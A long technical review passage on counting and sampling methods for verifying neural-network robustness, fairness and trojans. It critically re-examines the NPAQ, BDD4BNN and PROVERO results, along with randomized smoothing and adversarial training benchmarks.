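Researchers have also found exact encodings for other discrete networks, but have mostly used them to answer yes-or-no questions. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025), Kresse, Yu and colleagues studied networks made of two-input logic gates. Training selects one of the 16 possible functions for each gate. A gate needs at most four clauses, one for each combination of its inputs, and its output is the only helper variable. Each class has its own group of output bits, and the network predicts the class whose group has the most 1s. The encoding uses sorting circuits to compare the groups.

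Kresse and colleagues used a SAT solver to check whether any two similar inputs get different labels when the network is confident about one of them. Their networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates. They verified each network for fairness with respect to gender and ethnicity within eight hours, except those with more than 100 gates per layer on one credit-scoring dataset.

A counter could use much of the same formula, since the clauses for a gate fix its output completely. The variables that mark the winning class would need more care, because the paper defines them by one-way implications, which cause the same problem as the one-way clauses in a sorting circuit.

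Networks with several bits per weight are closer to what engineers deploy. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) encodes them exactly as linear inequalities over integers. For example, 1.2345 might become 5, meaning 5/4. A neuron rounds its weighted sum and limits it to a fixed range, so its output changes in steps, and Boolean variables indicate which step applies. The encoding needs at most four times as many inequalities as neurons.

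QVIP handled image classifiers with 858 to 894 neurons, 4- to 10-bit weights and 8-bit pixels. It determines whether a region contains an adversarial input, or how large a region can be before it contains one, but it does not count the adversarial inputs in a region.

Counting would be much harder at this scale. QVIP could check regions in which each of 784 pixels changes by up to 30 brightness levels, and such a region can contain about $10^{1400}$ images. The pixels are encoded in 6,272 bits, so a standard random XOR constraint over them would include more than 3,000 variables, compared with about 50 for NPAQ's 100-pixel images. Bit-vector counters such as CSB might help, but they still have to solve formulas of this size.

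Zhang and colleagues point out that reducing the precision of a network's weights can make a robust network lose its robustness, or make a non-robust network robust. A count for a binarized network therefore gives no guarantee about a full-precision network trained for the same task.

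## How well does NPAQ work, and are its counts correct?

NPAQ solved 97.1% of the formulas in its authors' benchmark. In the better of two independent checks, every count tested was within 20% of the exact value. But most of the benchmark formulas were small enough to solve by trying every input, and the checks did not cover the much larger input spaces that approximate counting was designed for.

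### The 2019 benchmark

Baluta and colleagues trained networks of four shapes on two datasets, the 100-pixel version of MNIST and the UCI Adult census data. The census data has 48,842 records, and the networks trained on it predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from 14 attributes encoded in 66 bits. They saved the networks at several stages of training, which gave them 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, or up to 53,010 counting batch-normalization values.

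Combining these networks with various properties produced 1,056 formulas. NPAQ had one processor core, 4 gigabytes of memory and 24 hours for each formula, with $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$. It solved 1,025 of them, including 984 within 12 hours each. It spent nearly all of the time counting rather than writing the formulas. The share of inputs that were solutions had little effect on the running time.

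Of the 31 formulas that ran out of time, 26 were about robustness. The table shows how many of 30 images timed out for each network and number of changed pixels.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Parameters | Up to 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 20 | 6,280 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 11,110 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100, 50 | 15,660 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 51,410 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 17 |

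NPAQ's overall success rate was 97.1%, but it failed more than half the time in the hardest group. Baluta and colleagues attribute the timeouts to depth, since 27 of the 31 came from the network with three hidden layers. But that network is also the widest and has more than three times as many parameters as the next largest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

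### How many formulas needed a counter?

Of the benchmark's 960 robustness formulas, 600 allow at most two changed pixels. Each of these 600 covers only 5,051 images, which a laptop can check almost instantly.

The largest robustness formulas allow exactly five changed pixels, which gives 75.3 million pictures. Running the largest network on all of them takes about 3.8 trillion multiplications and additions. At 10 billion a second, a modest rate for one modern core multiplying matrices, this would give an exact count in less than seven minutes, although Baluta and colleagues considered such neighbourhoods too large to check one picture at a time. NPAQ failed to finish 17 of the 30 five-pixel formulas in 24 hours.

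The other 96 formulas, about trojans and fairness, have input spaces of up to $2^{96}$ and $2^{66}$ members respectively, far too many to list. NPAQ solved 80 of the 96 within 12 hours and 91 within 24. These results best support counting over enumeration, though random sampling is still a good alternative when solutions are common.

### Changing the tolerance

Baluta and colleagues also measured how a tighter guarantee affects counting time. For the network with layers of 50 and 20 neurons, they used three fairness formulas, one each for marital status, race and gender. The table gives the counting time in hours at $\delta = 0.2$ and the limit on solutions per cell from ApproxMC's formula.

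| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Limit per cell | Marital status | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 72 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 118 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 227 | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 1,299 | 8.79 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| Last row of times divided by first | 18 | 26 | 11 | 12 |

The paper's figure of "16×" is the average of the three ratios. The slowdown occurs because at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the algorithm requires the solver to list about 18 times as many solutions in each cell. Each listed solution takes a solver call, so the number of calls depends on $\varepsilon$ as well as $\delta$, although Baluta and colleagues write that it depends only on $\delta$.

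Lowering $\delta$ adds rounds. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, reducing $\delta$ from 0.2 to 0.01 made the race and gender counts take nearly five times as long and the marital status count time out.

The estimates barely changed. For each formula, the largest and smallest differed by at most about 10%, even though $\varepsilon = 0.8$ permits an error of 80%. This is expected because the guarantee covers the worst case. If solutions fall into cells roughly independently, the count in a cell that averages 50 solutions typically varies by $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 14%. Taking the median of nine such cells reduces the typical error to about 6%. The faster setting is therefore enough for a user who wants a probable error of 6%, but a proven limit of 10% requires more computation.

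Sampling would have needed much less computation for these three formulas. The smallest count, for marital status, is about $9.6 \times 10^{16}$, which is 0.13% of $2^{66}$. A million random draws would yield about 1,300 solutions and estimate the count with a standard error of about 3%. On such a small network, this takes around a second.

Agreement between NPAQ's own runs is also weak evidence that the counts are right. All the runs used the same encoding and solver, so a bug in either could have shifted every estimate in the same direction.

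### Counting with a decision diagram

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced a tool that counts exactly by representing the network as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), without using clauses or a SAT solver. A BDD is a flowchart for a yes-or-no function. Each node tests one variable and has one exit for true and one for false. Every path tests the variables in the same order and ends at "yes" or "no". Paths that would continue identically share their remaining nodes, which can make the diagram much smaller than a list of all inputs.

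Cardinality constraints suit this format because the only thing that matters about the literals tested so far is how many were true. The neuron that is on when at least 2 of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ are true needs four nodes:

| Node | If true | If false | Assignments that lead to "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$, one more needed | Yes | No | 1 of 2 |
| $x_2$, one more needed | Yes | Test $x_3$ | 2 + 1 = 3 of 4 |
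| $x_2$, two more needed | Test $x_3$ | No | 1 + 0 = 1 of 4 |
| $x_1$, two more needed | Test $x_2$, one more needed | Test $x_2$, two more needed | 3 + 1 = 4 of 8 |

The last column shows how counting works. The program starts at the bottom of the diagram and adds the counts from each node's two exits, so it visits each node once. "At least $k$ of $n$" takes $k(n-k+1)$ nodes. For 50 of 100, that is 2,550 nodes, compared with about $10^{29}$ clauses for the direct translation into CNF.

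### From one neuron to a network

The tool builds the whole network block by block:

1. It builds a diagram for the input region. "At most two of 100 pixels have changed" is itself a cardinality constraint.
2. For each neuron in the first block, it builds a diagram that links the neuron's output to its constraint. It joins these diagrams with AND and keeps only inputs from the region.
3. It removes the input variables from a copy of the result. This leaves the set of output patterns that the block can produce from the region, and the next block only has to handle those patterns.
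4. It builds the next block in the same way, joins it to the earlier blocks and removes the variables between them. The result links the original pixels directly to the latest outputs.
5. After the output block, it has one diagram for each label, containing the pictures that get that label. It counts the pictures with the original label and subtracts them from the size of the region.

The third step is essential because a region of 5,051 pictures can produce at most 5,051 patterns, even if the block has 100 neurons and therefore $2^{100}$ conceivable outputs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, tested the effect of this step in BNNQuanalyst, an extended version of the tool. For one network with layers of 100 and 50 neurons and two changed pixels, the program took less than two seconds with the step and ran out of time or memory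 without it.

But the third step helps little when the region is the whole input space. On a small network with 36-pixel images, the tool took three hours and built 153 million nodes. With 64 pixels, it did not finish in eight hours. NPAQ's fairness and trojan formulas have 66 and 96 free bits and encode larger networks.

### The 2021 check

The first comparison used four networks, ten images per network, and three neighbourhoods per image (up to two, three or four changed pixels), for a total of 120 problems. BDD4BNN solved all of them, and NPAQ solved 115. On average, BDD4BNN was 5 to 1,340 times as fast as NPAQ, depending on the network and neighbourhood.

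It also appeared to show that NPAQ's counts were often wrong. With $\varepsilon = 0.8$, Zhang and colleagues reported that 89 of 115 estimates were inside the permitted range, 19 were above it and 7 were below it. The 26 failures were 22.6% of the total, slightly above the permitted 20%.

The number of failures alone doesn't contradict the guarantee, because 26 or more would occur over a quarter of the time if each estimate had a 20% chance of failing. But ApproxMC should fail far less often than that, since a typical error of 6% makes a failure at $\varepsilon = 0.8$ extremely unlikely. This many failures therefore suggests a bug or a mismatch between what the two tools counted.

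A mismatch is the likelier explanation. The 2021 paper defines an adversarial input as one whose label differs from the true label of the original image. NPAQ appears to compare it with the label that the network gives the original image. The definitions agree unless the network misclassifies the original. Suppose a network labels a "7" as "1", and labels the 5,051 pictures around it as follows:

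| Label | Pictures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,800 |
| 7 | 200 |
| Other | 51 |

There are 251 pictures with a label other than "1" and 4,851 with a label other than "7". Both counts are correct, but they differ by a factor of 19.

This situation was common in the experiment. The paper's results on safe distances show that the networks misclassified the original image in 14 of the 40 network-image pairs. These pairs account for 42 of the 120 problems, more than enough to explain 26 discrepancies.

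Under this explanation, using the true label should usually make NPAQ's counts look too low. The paper's averages fit this, with NPAQ below the exact count in eight of the ten groups with adversarial inputs. The paper's text describes the errors in the opposite direction, but Zhang and colleagues may have swapped "above" and "below" when they described the results. The paper computes the error as the true count minus the estimate, so a positive error means that NPAQ's estimate is too low.

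At least one of the supposedly exact averages is also wrong. For the network with layers of 100 and 50 neurons, the paper reports that an average of 97% of inputs with up to four changed pixels are adversarial. But its results on safe distances show that at most 3% of these inputs are adversarial for four of the ten images. Even if every input around the other six images were adversarial, the average could not exceed 68%, allowing for the one problem that NPAQ did not finish.

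### The 2023 check

The longer study by Zhang and colleagues counted inputs that the network labels differently from how it labels the original image. It covered 360 problems, using 30 images for each of four networks. BNNQuanalyst solved them all, while NPAQ reached the eight-hour time limit on 66.

All 294 of NPAQ's estimates were within 20% of the exact count. The guarantee allowed errors from −44% to +80%, and would have let about 59 of the estimates fall outside that range. This result supersedes the 2021 finding. It also fits the typical error of 6%, since the largest of 294 such errors should be just under 20%.

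None of the 294 estimates failed, which by the rule of three suggests a true failure rate below about 1%, compared with the permitted 20%. This bound is rough because the problems share networks and images, so they are not independent random draws.

NPAQ may have a small upward bias. In all ten groups with any adversarial inputs, its average was higher than the exact one, by 0.6% to 7.4%. Errors in random directions would rarely all be overestimates. The cause is unclear, but the effect is small compared with the tolerance.

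The close match also suggests that the program encodes neurons correctly, despite the gap in the printed proof, and that the solver's XOR bug did not seriously affect these 294 counts.

The trojan and fairness counts have no comparable check because decision diagrams can't handle the full input spaces. The proof behind ApproxMC applies equally to large and small spaces, so the robustness results give some reason to trust these counts too. But those results don't test the parts of the encoding specific to trojans and fairness, such as the two linked copies of a network in a fairness formula.

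### Which method is faster?

The advantage of decision diagrams shrinks as the neighbourhood grows. The table gives average times in seconds for a network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons. The last column is calculated, again assuming 10 billion multiplications and additions a second.

| Pixels changed, at most | Pictures | NPAQ | BNNQuanalyst, one core | BNNQuanalyst, 39 parallel workers | Trying every picture |
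|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 317 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Under 0.01 |
| 3 | 166,751 | 1,143 | 22 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 4.1 million | 4,090 | 707 | 38 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 79 million | Not tested | 17,156 | 734 | 87 |

The first three rows are averages over 30 images, and the last row uses ten, two of which did not finish on one core. Each extra pixel makes NPAQ about 3.6 times slower and single-core BNNQuanalyst at least 24 times slower. If NPAQ's trend continued, it would take about 14,600 seconds for five pixels, roughly as long as single-core BNNQuanalyst.

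In both comparisons, the decision diagrams solved every problem that NPAQ solved, but neither comparison went beyond four changed pixels. In separate tests on 80 problems for each distance, BDD4BNN failed on 5 with up to five changed pixels and on 32 with up to six. For the network with layers of 100 and 50 neurons, it failed on four of ten images with up to five changed pixels. In 2019, NPAQ failed on only four of 30 for a network of the same shape, but it had three times as long, and the two groups trained their networks separately.

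Trying every picture would have been faster than both tools in all these cases, as the last column of the table shows. Decision diagrams become more useful with larger images and narrow layers. A full-size MNIST image has 784 pixels, and 15.7 billion pictures differ from it in at most four of them. Trying them all on a network with four layers of 50 neurons would take about 20 hours on one core. BNNQuanalyst took an average of 74 seconds in its tests on ten images, while NPAQ ran out of time on 27 of 30 images for the same network and distance.

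Approximate counters have also improved. Besides producing certified counts, Yang and colleagues ran several counters without certificates on the 960 robustness formulas, with the same time limit.

| Counter | Input format | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ganak, exact | CNF | 424 |
| ApproxMC | CNF | 770 |
| ApproxMC-PB | Pseudo-Boolean constraints | 816 |
| ApproxMC-BNN | One constraint per neuron | 868 |

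Keeping each neuron whole therefore allowed 98 more problems to be solved than NPAQ's format did. For each of the 960 formulas, the same solver took at most 75 seconds to decide whether any adversarial input existed. Counting adversarial inputs is thus also much harder in practice than finding one. Yang and colleagues did not test BNNQuanalyst, so their results do not show whether the new counter is faster than decision diagrams.

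### The condition of the tool today

NPAQ is a research prototype from 2019, and its installation instructions are out of date. The code page, *NPAQ*, lists Python 2.7 as a requirement, which the Python developers stopped supporting in January 2020. It also specifies version 1.0.1 of the PyTorch machine-learning library and version 3 of ApproxMC, which has since reached version 7. The instructions still require Z3, another logic solver, although NPAQ's developers intended to remove that dependency.

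The code page also directs users to the project page for the trained networks, but that page now has little more than the paper's abstract. To repeat the robustness counts, users can instead start with the public benchmark data that Yang and colleagues released with their paper, and use their newer counter.

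## What do the counts say about adversarial robustness?

Baluta and colleagues drew 30 random images from the MNIST test set and used NPAQ to count the adversarial inputs around each one. They counted those with up to two changed pixels, and those with exactly three, four and five. The table gives the average share of inputs that were adversarial.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Test accuracy | Up to 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels |
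|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 21.2% | 38.7% |

For the network with one layer of 100 neurons, 11.1% corresponds to 561 of 5,051 pictures, and 22.3% to 16.8 million of 75.3 million. Testing a thousand random pictures per image would be enough to estimate an 11% share to within about two percentage points, and testing every picture would give the exact counts.

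The averages reported by Baluta and colleagues contradict their conclusion that the one-layer network, the least accurate of the four, has the fewest adversarial inputs. The network with layers of 100 and 50 neurons has fewer for up to four changed pixels, and the largest network has fewer for three. At five pixels the one-layer network has the lowest average, but NPAQ ran out of time on 17 of the 30 images for the largest network, so that network's average of 38.7% presumably covers only 13 images. Its average over all 30 could be anywhere from 16.8%, if the missing images had no adversarial inputs, to 73.4%, if every perturbed version of them was adversarial.

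The network may label some of the adversarial pictures correctly, since NPAQ appears to compare the label for each picture with the network's own label for the original rather than the true label. The one-layer network mislabels 24% of test images, so it probably mislabeled about seven of the 30 originals.

### Did adversarial training help?

Adversarial training means training a network on inputs altered to fool it. Earlier work had suggested that binarized networks might be more robust without it, and Baluta and colleagues tested this with NPAQ. They altered up to two pixels per image with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the slope of the network's error to choose the changes. In one defence, they prepared the altered images in advance and added them to the training set. In the other, they generated the images during training and replaced half of each batch with them. The table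 gives the average number of adversarial images among the 5,051 with up to two changed pixels, after one and five rounds (epochs) of retraining.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Plain | Prepared in advance, epoch 1 | Prepared in advance, epoch 5 | Generated during training, epoch 1 | Generated during training, epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 561 | 942 | 776 | 615 | 960 |
| 50, 20 | 789 | 1,063 | 1,249 | 664 | 932 |
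| 100, 50 | 518 | 639 | 431 | 961 | 804 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 664 | 607 | 890 | 549 | 619 |

The plain network had fewer adversarial inputs in 11 of the 16 comparisons, which Baluta and colleagues say confirms the earlier suggestion.

NPAQ's guarantee does not settle any of the 16 comparisons. With $\varepsilon = 0.8$, one estimate may be too high by a factor of 1.8 and the other too low by the same factor. Two estimates must therefore differ by a factor of more than $1.8^2 = 3.24$ before the guarantee shows which true count is larger. The biggest difference in the table is 961 against 518, a factor of 1.86. The guarantee is also weaker for an average than for a single count. Each estimate has up to a 20% chance of falling outside these limits, so the probability that all 30 independent estimates in an average are within them could be as low as $0.8^{30}$, or about 0.1%. For 80% confidence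 in two averages at once, the union bound requires $\delta = 0.0033$ for each of the 60 counts.

In the 2023 comparison, all of NPAQ's estimates were within 20% of the exact counts. If that also holds here, when two estimates differ by a factor of more than $1.2/0.8 = 1.5$, the larger estimate corresponds to the larger true count. Five of the 16 differences are that large, and all five favour the plain network.

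The counts are probably about right for these networks, but they are weak evidence about adversarial training. The result depends heavily on when training stops. For the largest network, training on altered images prepared in advance gave 607 adversarial inputs after one epoch and 890 after five, compared with 664 for the plain network. The comparison with the plain network reversed between those epochs in three of the eight training runs. If every comparison were a coin toss, the plain networks would do better in at least 11 of the 16 about 10% of the time. The comparisons are also not independent, because they all use the same four plain networks.

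Retraining also raised the one-layer network's accuracy from 76% to between 82% and 84%, so the comparison mixes the effect of the altered images with that of extra training. A better control would be a plain network given the same extra training on unaltered images. Because exact counts take so little computing time, the time spent running NPAQ would have been better used to train more networks.

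### PROVERO and adversarial hardness

PROVERO relies on sampling, so it can handle much larger networks than NPAQ. Baluta and colleagues tested it on 38 networks. Thirty-three classify MNIST digits and have 3,010 to 88,500 hidden units. The other five classify photographs from the large public ImageNet collection and have 15 to 50 million hidden units.

They measure robustness using adversarial density, the misclassified share of a region. They run PROVERO on regions of different sizes around an image, with $\theta = \eta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$. At these settings, a "Yes" rules out densities above 0.2%. The image's adversarial hardness is the size of the largest region that still gets a "Yes".

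They then compared hardness with the smallest change that two standard attacks needed to fool the network. Both attacks follow the slope of the network's error, which requires access to the network's internals. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated steps that increase the error while keeping the change to each pixel within a limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a change of small Euclidean length. Across 25 images per network, the correlation between hardness and the change needed averaged 0.858 for PGD and 0.844 for Carlini-Wagner.

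The individual correlations vary considerably, falling as low as 0.58 for PGD and 0.39 for Carlini-Wagner. For the five ImageNet networks, the averages are 0.72 and 0.65, so the relationship is weaker on the large networks, where a measure that needs little compute would be most useful.

Baluta and colleagues suggest using hardness to compare the robustness of two networks, but their correlations do not test this. Each correlation compares images within a single network. It shows that images that need a larger region before 0.1% of the inputs are adversarial also tend to need a larger change for an attack to succeed. Even if this correlation were perfect in both networks, the one with the greater hardness could still be easier to attack.

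The PROVERO paper also compares the tool with ERAN, a qualitative verifier that computes outer limits on the values each layer can produce from a region of inputs. If every output within the limits has the right label, the region is safe. If not, the result may be inconclusive, because the limits can include values that the network never produces. On the MNIST networks, ERAN was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs once each pixel could change by more than 0.05 on a 0-to-1 brightness scale. PROVERO finished all 35,431 tests within ten minutes each and gave a "Yes" or "No" in more than 95% of them. On the ImageNet networks, ERAN ran out of time, while PROVERO finished within 2,000 seconds per image.

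PROVERO achieves this gain in scale by checking a weaker property than ERAN does. ERAN returns "Yes" only when the region contains no adversarial input, whereas in the MNIST comparison, with a threshold of 0.0001 and a margin of 0.001, a "Yes" from PROVERO means that with high confidence at most 0.11% of the region is adversarial. Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO returned "Yes" wherever ERAN did, as expected, because a region without adversarial inputs has an adversarial density of 0. Where ERAN was inconclusive, a "Yes" from PROVERO does not establish whether the region contains an adversarial input.

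### Random changes and worst changes

An attacker doesn't draw changes at random, so the value of a density depends on how much better a search can do. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked this out for a linear classifier, whose errors all lie on the far side of a flat boundary. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of an image, and a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies are misclassified. Only the noise at right angles to the boundary matters, and it follows a normal distribution. The distance from the image to the nearest error is therefore

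$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$.

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. This distance does not depend on the number of coordinates, but the length of the noise does. The noise typically moves a small colour image with 3,072 coordinates by $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$, so an attacker who knows the right direction needs a change 24 times smaller than the noise. Lowering the error rate helps surprisingly little. At an error rate of one in a million, the nearest error is at 0.48, and at one in a trillion it is at 0.70, still only an eighth of the length of the noise.

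Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that several image classifiers came close to this formula. That would also explain why PROVERO's hardness correlates with attacks, since the density of errors and the distance to the nearest one are closely related when boundaries are nearly flat. But the formula can fail badly for individual images. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.08$ were labeled "miniature poodle". The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could choose any wrong label found an error at 0.024, less than a thousandth of the length of the noise.

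For any classifier, a high density of errors among noisy copies of an image implies that errors are close to typical noisy copies. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a fraction $\mu$ of noisy copies are errors, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. Errors can still be close when the density is low, because a small pocket of errors right next to the original image adds almost nothing to the density.

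### How far the two measures diverge

Probabilistic robustness is the share of random perturbations that leave a label correct, which is 1 minus the adversarial density. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured it alongside robustness to attacks for 229 networks. The table shows three versions of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The noise is uniform, up to 0.03 per pixel, and the attack is AutoAttack, a demanding standard test.

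| Training | Correct without noise | Correct under noise | Images with density of at most 1% | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 89.8% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 94.9% | 0% |
| Adversarial, using PGD | 83.8% | 99.6% | 98.0% | 46.3% |

The two middle columns include only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. For the ordinary network, a density test with a 1% limit would pass nine out of ten of those images, yet the attack fooled that network every time. Training with noise cut the average density from 2.4% to 0.9% without making the network harder to attack.

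Adversarial training improved both measures, and its advantage grew with the noise. With noise of up to 0.12, the ordinary network was correct 47% of the time, the noise-trained one 70% and the adversarially trained one 95%. However, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 11 percentage points. The improvement is the opposite of what NPAQ's counts suggested for binarized networks, and it is based on far more networks. This is another reason not to generalize from the 11 comparisons out of 16, although PRBench did not test binarized networks.

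Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at density, since adversarial training already improves it. A chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for such methods on the grounds that adversarial training is too conservative, and that robustness to most perturbations instead of all of them sacrifices less accuracy and takes less computation. The chapter's method trains on the random perturbations with the highest losses. In PRBench, it kept accuracy at 90% and was correct on 98.7% of noisy images, but its robustness was 33% against PGD with 20 steps and 0% against Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack. It also took twice as long per epoch as PGD training.

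Among networks that do resist attacks, the two measures can rank training methods in opposite orders. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) introduced a method that generates altered images by a partly random search and gives the most extreme ones slightly less weight. The results below compare it with ordinary PGD training, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Correct under noise, scale 0.1 | Correct under noise, scale 0.2 | Correct under PGD attack |
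|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 95.3% | 77.0% | 45.8% |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 95.5% | 80.6% | 32.5% |

The new method had the best result under noise for both datasets and both network types, but it always did worse than PGD training under attack. The paper attributes this to the lower weight on extreme images, though the search seems to matter more. Without the weighting, the same network was still correct on 79.8% of images at the larger noise scale and 32.2% under attack.

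Density still suits accidental faults, such as noise from a camera's sensor, provided that the sampled noise resembles the real noise.

### Turning a density into a guarantee

A density does limit what an attacker can do against one defence, randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$. To label an input, $g$ adds Gaussian noise to it many times and returns the label that $f$ gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the input before the label can change. With two labels, the proof goes as follows.

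1. Suppose $f$ labels noisy copies of $x$ as "7" with probability $p > 1/2$, and an attacker moves $x$ by a vector $\delta$ (here a change to the input, not a failure probability). The label from $g$ stays "7" if noisy copies of $x+\delta$ still get "7" more than half the time.
2. Let $S$ be the set of inputs that $f$ labels "7". We know only that a noisy copy of $x$ lands in $S$ with probability $p$, so we look for the worst case: the set with this property that noisy copies of $x+\delta$ hit least often.
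3. Compare how likely the noise is to produce a point $z$ from $x+\delta$ and from $x$. The ratio is $\exp\left(\frac{2\,\delta\cdot(z-x)-\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$, which grows as $z$ moves in the direction of $\delta$. The worst $S$ consists of the points with the lowest ratios, because exchanging any of them for points with higher ratios would make "7" more likely around $x+\delta$. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which *UniCR* (2022) states in full.
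4. The worst $S$ is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For $S$ to have probability $p$ around $x$, the boundary must be at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$.
5. The attacker's move brings the input closer to the boundary by $\|\delta\|$, so the probability of "7" is now at least $\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\right)$. This is above 1/2 exactly when

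$$\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

This is the same distance as in the linear case, with $\mu = 1-p$. The nearest error is exactly this far away for a linear classifier and at least this far away for a smoothed classifier, whatever $f$ is.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, but random tests can give a lower bound on it. If $f$ labels all the noisy copies "7", we can convert the clean-test numbers from the second section directly into a certified distance. The table uses $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99% confidence.

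| Noisy copies, all labelled "7" | Proven limit on the density | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| 459 | 1% | 1.16 |
| 4,603 | 0.1% | 1.55 |
| 4.6 million | One in a million | 2.38 |
| 5.1 trillion | $2^{-40}$ | 3.52 |

Increasing the number of tests a thousandfold, from 4,603 to 4.6 million, extends the certified distance by only about half. Adding more noise also extends it, but makes the images harder to classify. A change of length 1 could raise one colour value from zero to its maximum, or change 100 values by a tenth of the range. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of images against changes of length 0.5, using a smoothed classifier that was 67% accurate on unaltered images. Against changes of length 3, they certified 12% of images, using a smoothed classifier that was 44% accurate on unaltered images.

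The certificate applies to $g$ and not to $f$, which may have adversarial inputs arbitrarily close to $x$. Baluta and colleagues recommend the candidate for $f$ with the lower density, even if its nearest error is closer, so their advice holds only for networks run with smoothing. They also tested PROVERO on PixelDP, an earlier form of smoothing with a looser certificate. On 25 images, PROVERO returned "Yes" for a density threshold of 1% in regions five times as large as those PixelDP had certified. The gap may come from PixelDP's loose bound or from the difference between density and worst case, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

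NPAQ's robustness counts do not provide this kind of certificate, even for a smoothed network. Suppose a classifier takes a vote over all 5,051 pictures that differ from its input in at most two pixels, and all of them get the label "7". If an attacker changes one pixel, the vote runs over the 5,051 pictures around the new input, and 4,851 of these were not in the original set. Only the other 200 are known to get the label "7", so changing a single pixel could reverse the result.

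Smoothing works with Gaussian noise because a small change to the input barely affects how likely each noisy copy is. Black-and-white pictures need noise with the same property, such as flipping each pixel independently with probability 0.2. Changing one pixel of the input then makes any given noisy picture at most four times as likely, since $0.8/0.2 = 4$. If 10% of noisy copies get a wrong label before the change, at most 40% do afterwards, so most are still labelled "7". To measure that 10% by counting, NPAQ would need to weight each picture by its probability under the noise, whereas random sampling can estimate it directly.

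## What do the counts say about trojans?

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a network. The rule makes the network assign a label the attacker chose to any input that contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the standard attack, the attacker stamps a small patch on some training images and changes their labels to the target label. The trained network behaves normally on ordinary images, so its test accuracy does not reveal the trojan.

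Baluta and colleagues used NPAQ to measure how well such attacks work. If $M$ is the set of trigger pixels, $t$ the trigger pattern and $l$ the target label, the property is

$$\bigwedge_{j \in M} (x[j] = t[j]) \;\land\; y = l.$$

The trigger fixes four of the 100 pixels, which leaves $2^{96}$ possible images.

The trojan experiments used an attack adapted from one designed for networks with real-valued weights. The attack picks internal neurons at random, uses gradient descent to find a trigger that activates them, and retrains the network on a mix of ordinary images and images with the trigger. Four network shapes and five target labels gave 20 trojaned networks, each saved after 1, 10 and 30 epochs. NPAQ finished 55 of the 60 counts within 24 hours, and all five timeouts were for the largest network shape.

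### Two measures of one attack

The usual way to measure a trojan is to stamp the trigger on test images and see how many get the target label. Baluta and colleagues did this too, and checked whether the test images and the counts gave the same answer about which of the three stages had the most effective trojan. The two methods gave the same stage for 10 of the 20 networks. Choosing stages at random would produce about seven matches, and one of the ten was automatic because NPAQ finished only one count for that network. The trojan was most effective on the test images at the last stage for 14 networks, but the count was highest there for only five.

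| Neurons in each hidden layer | Target label | Epoch | Share of all $2^{96}$ images | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 10 | 12.11% | 61.85% |
| 100 | 9 | 30 | 0.19% | 77.70% |
| 50, 20 | 5 | 1 | 28.91% | 26.66% |
| 50, 20 | 5 | 30 | 9.38% | 54.90% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5 | 10 | 13.67% | 8.44% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5 | 30 | 25.39% | 11.96% |

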